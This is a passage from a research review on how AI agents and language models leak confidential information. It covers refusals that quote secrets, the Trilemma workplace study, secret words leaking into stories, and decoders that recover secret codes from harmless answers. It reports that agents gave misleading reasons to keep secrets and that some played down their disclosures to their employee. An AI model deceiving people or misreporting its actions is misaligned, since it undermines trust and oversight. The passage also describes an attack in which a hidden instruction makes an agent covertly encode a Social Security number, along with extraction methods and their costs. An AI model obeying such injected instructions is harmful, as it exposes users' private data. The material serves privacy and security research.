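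A protected value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 attempts. In 25 of these, the model complied with the request. In the other 27, it declined but quoted the value in its refusal, so a tester who counted refusals as safe would have missed more than half of the leaks. An invented example of such a refusal is "I can't confirm that Blue Harbour Foods is the exporter."

Three of the nine set-ups never leaked and a few accounted for most of the leaks, so the average leak rate of 5.8% doesn't describe a typical model. The share of leaking refusals could also differ for other business facts, because a refusal can easily repeat a company's name, but giving away a pricing strategy would take a sentence or more.

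### A private reason for a public choice

In the tests described so far, an agent could protect the secret by declining to answer. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave declining a downside by giving agents a secret that was the true reason for their own behaviour.

Four fictional employees are each represented by an agent, and the agents divide up the team's work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, are data scientists. One of them must work with Bob on the first task, and the other gets the second task. Both have told colleagues in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed them, and have asked those colleagues to keep this private. Their agents can read those messages. Another agent chairs the discussion and asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

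An agent seeking the second task could reveal the real reason, invent another or decline to explain. An agent counted as disclosing the preference if it named Bob, or working with him, as the problem, even if it didn't mention the harassment. The private messages also included the less dramatic fact that each woman felt badly prepared for the second task.

The researchers ran each of seven open-weight models ten times at each of three levels of confidentiality instruction. Each run included one agent for Alice and one for Carol, for a total of 140 agent instances per level.

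| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the preference about Bob | Disclosed being unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% |
| Not to reveal or hint at what the employee shared privately | 29% | 12% |
| Strict and specific ban on disclosing personal information and preferences | 1% | 16% |

The strict instruction almost eliminated disclosure of the preference but had no clear effect on the other fact. About 59% of agents gave false or misleading reasons without a confidentiality instruction, compared with 76% under the middle version and 69% under the strict one. A model that keeps a secret well may therefore be doing it by misleading people. Under the middle instruction, Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the preference but often misled the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol misled them less and disclosed more.

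Secrecy did not get the work organized either. Under the middle instruction, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, because usually neither agent gave way.

### Why the agents disclosed it

Taraz and colleagues read the written reasoning of 38 agents that had disclosed one of the two facts. Most had noticed that the preference was confidential. Even the ten that had been given no confidentiality instruction had all worked out from the private messages that they shouldn't pass it on.

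The agents often failed to apply this to the sentence they were about to send. Of the 14 agents the researchers could check, eight looked only for explicit details, such as Bob's name, and missed what a reader could infer. One of these planned to call "the pairing" a hard constraint, although everyone knew the pairing meant Bob. The other six examined the sentence, but five sent it anyway, for example because they thought the reader had already guessed.

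The chair's question also contributed to disclosure by listing possible obstacles, including "a colleague". Ten of the 14 agents that had seen the list took it as permission to name that category. Agents typically disclosed information after a deadline, a direct question or a threat to settle the matter by coin flip. About five of the 38 agents later played down what they had revealed when reporting to their employee.

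These explanations are less certain than the disclosure rates. Most of the 38 agents ran on two models, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what produced its answer. The sample also included only agents that had disclosed something. Agents that kept the secret faced deadlines and direct questions too, so the sample can't show how much these increased the risk.

The agents treated the lack of preparation differently. None of those that disclosed it had considered it confidential. They reasoned that it concerned their own employee's skills and so was theirs to share, or that mentioning it early would protect her if the work went badly. This is defensible, since Alice had told a colleague that she might bring it up herself. The instructions also focused on harm to colleagues, such as someone learning that they are disliked, which may be why the agents protected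 one fact and not the other.

### Facts that help with the task

A fact can also leak because it is useful for the agent's task. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PiSAs* with 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning jobs or scheduling events. Each scenario had fixed rules for the correct decision, so the researchers knew which facts the agent needed. They sorted the unneeded facts into three kinds and measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol passed on each kind despite a strong privacy instruction.

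| Kind of fact | Example | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and irrelevant | A holiday plan, when the task is to assign a repair | 0.2% |
| Private detail attached to a needed fact | The medical appointment that makes someone unavailable at 10 | 35.7% |
| Seems relevant, but the rules don't depend on it | A colleague's opinion of who deserves the job | 42.9% |

The first and third examples are only illustrations. The result for irrelevant facts doesn't show that the model was protecting them, since the task didn't call for them. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, asked agents directly, and almost none refused.

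Gupta and colleagues counted a fact if it appeared, in any of three runs, in the notes the agent collected before making its decision. They did not check messages to outsiders, so these percentages are not ordinary leak rates. Some facts in the last row would not be secret in most offices. The rows can still be compared, because the model, instruction and scoring were the same.

Two emails from the study by Fu and colleagues show that usefulness can't explain every leak. In one, an agent negotiating a software discount told the supplier about a planned acquisition, which supported its argument that the company would soon need more licences. In the other, an agent negotiating an office lease offered the landlord $50 per square foot and added that the company's maximum was $52 and that it would walk away at $54. Revealing these limits weakened the company's position, so the agent didn't do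 it to get a better deal. It may have treated the limits as ordinary terms of the offer, especially since they appeared in the same draft as the terms it was supposed to send.

Fu and colleagues ran 125 such office tasks, each with four facts the message needed and four it should leave out. GPT-5 leaked at least one of the unwanted facts in 27.8% of the tasks, and Grok-3 in 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 15.8%, but it also left out almost half of the needed facts. The models took some account of the recipient. GPT-5 disclosed 4.2% of the unwanted facts to people outside the company and 18.1% to colleagues of equal rank. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the judging model missed leaks much more often than it reported false ones.

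GPT-5 also leaked substantially more when the user asked for a thorough message, even though the request mentioned no confidential facts. The rate nearly doubled when the user listed specific material to include, but some of those lists contained the confidential facts. An agent that includes them is following its user's instructions, which is a different failure from revealing the company's rent limit unprompted.

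### Rules, clean copies and filters

A price floor has no set format for a filter to match, but a developer can write an instruction that names it. Instructions to withhold information have had effects ranging from a small reduction in leaks to near-complete protection. When GPT-5 was given a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, the share of office tasks in which it leaked some fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts in its messages also fell, from 93% to 81%. The strict instruction in Trilemma worked far better, perhaps because it also ruled out vague substitutes such as "personal reasons". But Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario, and their strict version was both more forceful and more specific, so we can't tell which change reduced the leaks.

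A specific rule protects only the facts its author thought of, as the disclosures about being unprepared suggest. Emphatically telling a model to hide a value can also sometimes make that value easier to infer.

When facts leak because they are useful, it may be better to give the agent a version without the private details. An agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy at 10, but not that they are seeing a doctor. Gupta and colleagues found that supplying such versions, with a privacy warning on each fact, substantially reduced violations. However, someone has to decide in advance what each task requires, and the company wanted the agent to make that judgement.

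Ordinary software can remove some facts before the model reads them. In Lee and Lee's tests, a filter kept company names from reaching the model in all 105 cases where the names were in labelled fields. It failed in all seven measurable cases where they appeared elsewhere, such as in free text or a scanned attachment. Price limits and clients' plans often appear in emails and memos, so this kind of filter would miss many business facts.

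### A price floor next to an API key

None of these studies compares a business fact with a credential under the same conditions. Fu and colleagues come closest, because some of their confidential facts were credentials. But they grouped credentials with source code and security reports, and reported leakage by type only for Grok-3. So we don't know whether an agent that reveals a price floor would also reveal an API key from the same file.

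A fair test of how easily an agent leaks prices and keys would need tasks in which each is useful. Emailing a customer gives the agent a reason to discuss prices but no reason to mention a key, even if both are in the same file. The researchers would also need a task such as helping a contractor connect to the company's systems, where the key is useful. They could then compare the two secrets when each helps with the task and when it doesn't, under the same confidentiality rule.

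Scoring by exact match would catch a copied key but miss a price floor described as "a fifth lower". One solution is to have a reader see the agent's message, then pick each secret from 16 equally plausible options. A reader who learned nothing from the message would be right about 6% of the time for either secret, so researchers could compare a paraphrased price with a copied key on the same scale.

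## Hints that reveal a secret the model never states

A text can give away a secret without stating it, paraphrasing it or answering questions about it. Holtzman and West (2026) tested this with short stories in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. They put a secret word such as "violin" in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a story on any subject. None of the stories contained the secret word, but in the one Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote when the secret was "violin", a woman finds an old stringed instrument and draws a bow across it.

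### A secret word in a story

In one test, another copy of the same model read two stories with different secret words and had to pick the one whose secret was a particular word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, it read a single story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word.

| Model | Picked the right story | Named the exact word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 8 of 30 |
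| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 1 of 30 |

Each percentage comes from only 15 stories. These make 105 pairs, and the researchers asked about both words in every pair, with the stories in both orders, which gave 420 answers. Their statistical tests treat the answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The scores above 70% are still convincing, because the same four models also scored above 50% with two other lists of words.

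Models could also pick up hints in stories that other models wrote. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so testers who use a weak model to detect the hints could underestimate the leak.

This kind of leakage also happens with details that aren't secret. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), Gonen, Blevins and colleagues had already found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced what 13 models wrote. They called this semantic leakage, but "thematic leakage" is clearer here because a model that translates its system prompt also leaks meaning. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that a detail about one person can influence what a model writes about another. For example, a prompt saying that Henry likes koalas can affect what the model writes about Michael's favourite food.

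Telling the models to keep the word secret usually reduced thematic leakage. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without calling it secret, readers picked the right story at least 97% of the time for four of the five models compared. The instruction lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by much more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction.

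### Which words and tasks leak

GPT-5.4's accuracy as a reader of its own stories varied widely by word: 100% for "entropy", 86% for "justice", 4% for "copper" and 0% for "bracket". These results suggest but do not establish that abstract ideas leak and dull objects don't.

However, a reader with a fixed preference for certain stories would produce the same pattern. Suppose GPT-5.4 always picks the more philosophical story, whichever word the question is about. If the "entropy" story is the most philosophical of the 15 and the "bracket" story the least, the scores for those words would be 100% and 0%, even if neither story contains a trace of its secret. The average over all the words would be 50%, not far from GPT-5.4's actual 42%.

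Comparing whole lists of words gives better evidence. The main list included distinctive words such as "lighthouse" and "cactus". When it was replaced with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, such as "pair", "panel" and "processing", the scores of the four leakiest models fell from 70–79% to 60–70%. A word that suggests a setting or a plot probably leaks more easily than one that could appear in any story.

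The task affected leakage even more than the choice of words:

| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Five-paragraph essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 56.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

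Short jokes leaked nothing because the models kept repeating the same ones. Opus wrote an identical joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A story requires many choices of setting, character and plot, and the secret can affect any of them. Essays were almost as long as stories but leaked much less, except for Llama's, where the secret seemed to influence the topic. When the secret was "violin", for example, Llama wrote about live music.

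Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message increased leakage in stories for all five models, to 94% for DeepSeek.

Holtzman and West also tried giving the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama, the reader's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%. The decoy partly protected the secret with DeepSeek and Opus but did little with Sonnet.

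In the harder test with decoys, readers named the real secret in 12 of 75 stories and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. The researchers take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. This is weak evidence, because with so few correct guesses, the two groups of stories would not overlap about one time in five by chance.

### Hints given on purpose

Sometimes a model has to hint at what it knows. In the party game The Chameleon, every player except one, the outsider, knows a secret word. Each player says one word to show that they know the secret, and the outsider tries to blend in. If the others identify the outsider, the outsider can still win by guessing the secret.

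In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had four copies of GPT-5 play a game in which every player except one, the outsider, knew which of 16 words was the secret. The players who knew the word identified the outsider 64% of the time but never won, because their hints let the outsider work out the word. They could have won 23% of the games by giving meaningless hints and always voting for the first player. Telling the models to conceal more information hardly helped.

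*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) scored how much a single hint reveals a secret word to an outsider, from 0 if the outsider can only guess to 100 if the outsider is certain of the word. Most models scored between 50 and 75. People scored 34, but this makes them look better than they were because the researchers used the best of three human hints for each word. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12, but its hints were also nearly useless to a partner who knew the secret. The kind of word made little difference: the average score was 50.0 for concrete categories and 47.6 for abstract ones.

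### Avoiding a theme can reveal it

A developer might try to stop thematic leakage by telling the model to avoid everything associated with the secret. When Holtzman and West did this, the reader's score fell well below chance for six of the seven models, to 30% or less, including 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek stayed close to chance, at 48%.

Someone who picks the right story only 25% of the time could score 75% by always choosing the other one. With "patience" as its secret, for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. Nothing steers the other story away from patience, so it usually looks like the better match.

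The attacker needs to know which instruction the model received, because reversing the answers for a model that writes towards its secret would make them worse. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous absences raised its score to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok 4, but the score stayed below 50% for the other four models in this test.

With the stronger instruction, readers named the exact word in 2 of 210 attempts across all seven models, down from 45. The instruction therefore helps against an attacker who has no idea what the secret is, but much less against one with a short list of candidates.

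A model can reveal a secret by avoiding it. When told to avoid all associations with the secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those whose secrets were "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room, so someone who had read a few of the other stories could have guessed the secret from the missing lighthouse.

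### The missing number

A secret number can go missing in the same way. Suppose a model has a secret code between 00 and 99, and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If the model never writes the secret but picks evenly among the other 99 values, then the number of those values that are still missing after n numbers is on average

99 × (98/99)^n

After 300 numbers, about five other values are missing by chance, which leaves the attacker with about six candidates. After 1,000 numbers, the secret is almost certainly the only one missing.

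Fairoze and colleagues call this tendency suppression, and define it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret no less often than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.63, so in 10,000 two-digit numbers it would write a secret two-digit code about 37 times, instead of the 100 expected by chance.

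Real models pick some numbers more often than others, even when they have no secret to keep. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that they favour certain numbers, such as 42, and *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained as assistants overuse 7. A missing number may just be one the model rarely picks, so an attacker first has to learn how often the model normally picks each number.

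Fairoze and colleagues gave each model 1,000 random codes, one at a time, and collected its answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a list of random numbers. They then trained a small model, the decoder, to work out the code from the answers. When they shuffled the codes so that they no longer matched the answers, the decoder did hardly better than chance, which confirms that the original answers contained information about the codes.

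The eight commercial models had refused all 160 direct requests, but the decoder recovered every two-digit code from the answers of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit codes, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For eight-digit codes, it did best with Gemini, recovering 41% of the digits, which would rarely be enough to give the whole code.

These results are best cases, because the researchers report the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. The two-digit result is also less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 100 possible codes and the decoder had trained on other answers for every code in the test. Such training can't explain the four-digit result, because nearly all of those test codes were new to the decoder.

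A missing number can't fully explain the four-digit result either. A list of 100 numbers omits at least 9,900 of the 10,000 possible codes, so the secret code's absence alone can't identify it. The model probably also avoids numbers that resemble the code, such as those that start with the same digit. A tenth of the possible codes start with any given digit, so their absence from the list is easy to notice.

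Leading digits leaked most. With eight-digit codes, the decoder always recovered the first digit from Gemini. The best attack on Opus worked from left to right, using each recovered digit to choose the next request. It raised the recovery of four-digit codes from 44% to 82%. On Gemini, the same method did worse than fixed requests.

GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. The researchers report that neither leaked above chance with codes of four or more digits, but their own first-digit results suggest an exception. With eight-digit codes, the decoder got Grok's first digit right more than 30% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

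### Stronger protection, more leakage

If a model leaks a number by avoiding it, a more forceful instruction to protect it could make the leak worse. To test this, Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on answers given under their standard instruction, then used it on answers given under four others. The table shows the share of digits the decoder recovered from two-digit codes. Guessing would recover 10%.

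| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64.3% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Strict rule, with the code placed after it | 46.7% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Standard instruction | 43.3% | 42.0% | 70.3% |
| One short sentence | 5.4% | 17.0% | 69.5% |
| Personal file with a general note on confidentiality | 4.5% | 8.3% | 65.6% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most under the most emphatic instruction. Gemini leaked about equally under all five instructions and avoided the code almost completely under each one.

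The figures may be low partly because the decoder had not been trained on those instructions. But this can't explain why it did better under the formal policy than under the instruction it had been trained on. The researchers also measured suppression separately and found almost none under the casual wordings. A bigger weakness is that each figure comes from one run with only ten test codes. The formal policy was also longer and more detailed than the others, so the difference may be due to its length or detail rather than its emphasis.

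A developer therefore faces a tradeoff, because stricter instructions can make a model state a secret outright much less often, as they did in the tests with workplace agents. The better choice depends on whether an outsider is more likely to ask for the secret or to collect hundreds of numbers from the model.

The way the prompt presents the code also matters. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues either labelled it a secret code or listed it as one line in a file about the user. They also varied how many other numbers the prompt contained. The table shows how often they recovered the complete two-digit code. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

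| Model | Secret code, few other numbers | Secret code, more numbers | Line in a file, few other numbers | Line in a file, more numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 44.6% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8% | 29.0% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

Results for Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little. But for three of the four models, a code that stood out leaked far more than one buried among other details. The decoder recovered the other two-digit numbers in the prompt no more often than chance, which is strong evidence that the leak comes from the model protecting a value, not just from having it in the context.

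The evidence that suppression predicts which models leak is weaker. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models in this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models.

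Opus, for example, avoided its code less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 compared with 0.69) but leaked more. The decoder's remaining uncertainty was 4.18 bits for Opus's code and 5.54 bits for GPT-5.4's, equivalent to choosing among 18 and 47 equally likely codes, respectively.

### Why numbers and concepts leak differently

A secret can influence a text only where it is relevant to a choice the model makes. If the secret is a code like 73, a list of random numbers gives the model a chance to avoid it at every step. A story offers few such chances, and 73 suggests no particular setting or character. A secret word like "violin" could influence a story by suggesting an orchestra, a music shop or a lonely child practising, but it has no obvious connection to any number.

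The results mostly follow this pattern. Fairoze and colleagues recovered the most from lists of numbers the same length as the code, and almost nothing from creative writing or longer conversations. But in Holtzman and West's tests, stories leaked the most.

The division isn't absolute, however. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a model that it loved either owls or trains and that this love should colour its answers, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Amram calculated how probable each sequence was under a base model (one without the later training that makes it an assistant) after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after a description of a train-loving one. Comparing the two probabilities gave an owl score. When scores were combined over 30 sequences, the owl-lover's set scored higher than the train-lover's 96%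 of the time. Asking a model directly which assistant had written the numbers gave 61% or 68%, depending on the model, where chance is 50%.

So a concept can leave traces in numbers even when a reader looking for themes can't see them, though it doesn't always. When Amram gave the model a secret wish to either harm or befriend the user, the method could tell the two wishes apart in ordinary text but not in numbers.

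A model can also reveal a secret number through text that contains no digits. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret, had them answer 178 real user requests, and then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder recovered the secret from the remaining text alone 61% of the time for Opus, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, answer length alone was enough to recover it 41% of the time. Identifying one of ten possible secrets is much easier than finding a longer code, but the result shows that filtering numbers out of the answers would not stop the leak.

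*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports a similar result for models that process images, with up to 80% success in inferring hidden context from answers to harmless requests.

A model told to avoid a subject may still hint at it because it has to process the words that name it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention certain concepts. The concepts remained detectable in the model's internal activity, and its text was slightly closer to them in meaning than when the prompt left them out. This shift was larger for "password" and "knife" than for most of the others. But the concepts were less detectable than when the researchers asked the model to include them.

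### Larger and more capable models

In Holtzman and West's tests, leakage rose sharply with model size. Readers did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but scored 84% on stories by the 70-billion version. For Gemma 3, the score was 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83–84% with 12 or 27 billion. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) had already studied how leakage varies with model size, though without secrets, and Holtzman and West report that it also found more leakage in larger models.

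One possible reason is that larger models keep better track of the system prompt while writing a long text. But in these tests, the model that wrote the text was usually also the one that tried to find the secret in it, and the researchers report results with other readers only for their five main models. The small models may therefore have seemed to leak less because they were bad at finding the secrets.

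Fairoze and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but their evidence is mixed. The two resistant models are smaller or faster versions of models that leak, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also small and cheap, and the decoder recovered the first digit of its eight-digit codes 93% of the time. They also found that higher-ranked models wrote less varied digits, but removing either of two models from the comparison made this result statistically insignificant, and digit variety doesn't directly measure leakage.

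The evidence about training is better because it comes from comparing four stages of the same open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think. The decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit code fell from 2.91 bits at the base stage to 1.37 bits after the final stage, equivalent to going from between seven and eight equally likely codes to between two and three. Most of the drop came from training on example answers and from the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. But even the base model leaked a lot, since the uncertainty would be 6.64 bits if nothing leaked.

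In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that telling open models not to mention a word can make the word more likely to come next. This related effect didn't grow steadily with model size, and was strongest in some mid-sized models and almost absent in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest. They mainly compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability much later in the text, so part of the effect may just be that the word had appeared recently.

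A model's result with one kind of secret doesn't predict its result with another. GPT-5.4 leaked 99.5% of the digits in two-digit codes, but its stories were among the hardest to infer a secret from.

### Personal facts and Social Security numbers

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether personal facts leave traces in a model's writing. They gave Opus different subsets of 15 remembered facts about an invented user, had it write routine messages, and trained a decoder to tell whether each fact had been in the context. Opus wrote one email explaining changes in the user's productivity at work. The decoder correctly inferred from it that the context included a note about reading two books on adoption, though the email never mentioned that reading.

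The decoder detected 63.8% of the facts that were present but wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that were absent. A second model that looked for the facts in the text detected 8.2% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. When the researchers lowered the decoder's rate of wrong flags to match the second model's, the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present.

With so many false alarms, a single message reveals little about a rare fact. If one user in ten has read books on adoption and the decoder works equally well for every user, only about 18% of the users it flags will have read such books. The test also covered only one user's profile, and the attacker had to know in advance which facts to look for.

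The researchers used a more active attack to extract Social Security numbers. They placed a random number in a personal assistant agent's files and sent the agent a hidden instruction to encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. Neither Opus nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had revealed the number in about 350 direct requests each, which is consistent with the low rates of direct disclosure in PrivDrift. But the attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini.

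Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials while working out how to encode it, so an ordinary filter could have caught most of those leaks. Gemini never wrote it openly. Unlike the lists of random numbers, these replies leaked the secret because the attacker told the model how to encode it, so they provide little evidence about accidental hints.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker can recover a code from harmless answers only if they know which model the assistant uses and how many digits the code has. The prompt must also single out the code as something to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular value to avoid.

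The attacker does most of the work in advance, collecting thousands of answers from the public version of the model using codes the attacker chose. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that the largest fixed set of requests for two-digit codes would cost about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The best attack on Opus's four-digit codes took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. The attacker can then reuse the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model, with as few as one request per digit. The assistant still has to answer those requests, and one that only discusses hotel bookings might refuse to list random numbers.

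Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write a protected number exactly as often as any other. This would remove the clue, but the secret would then sometimes appear by coincidence. A list of 100 random two-digit numbers would contain it about 63% of the time. A tester who searched for exact matches would count each of those lists as a leak, although an attacker would learn nothing from the number's appearance.
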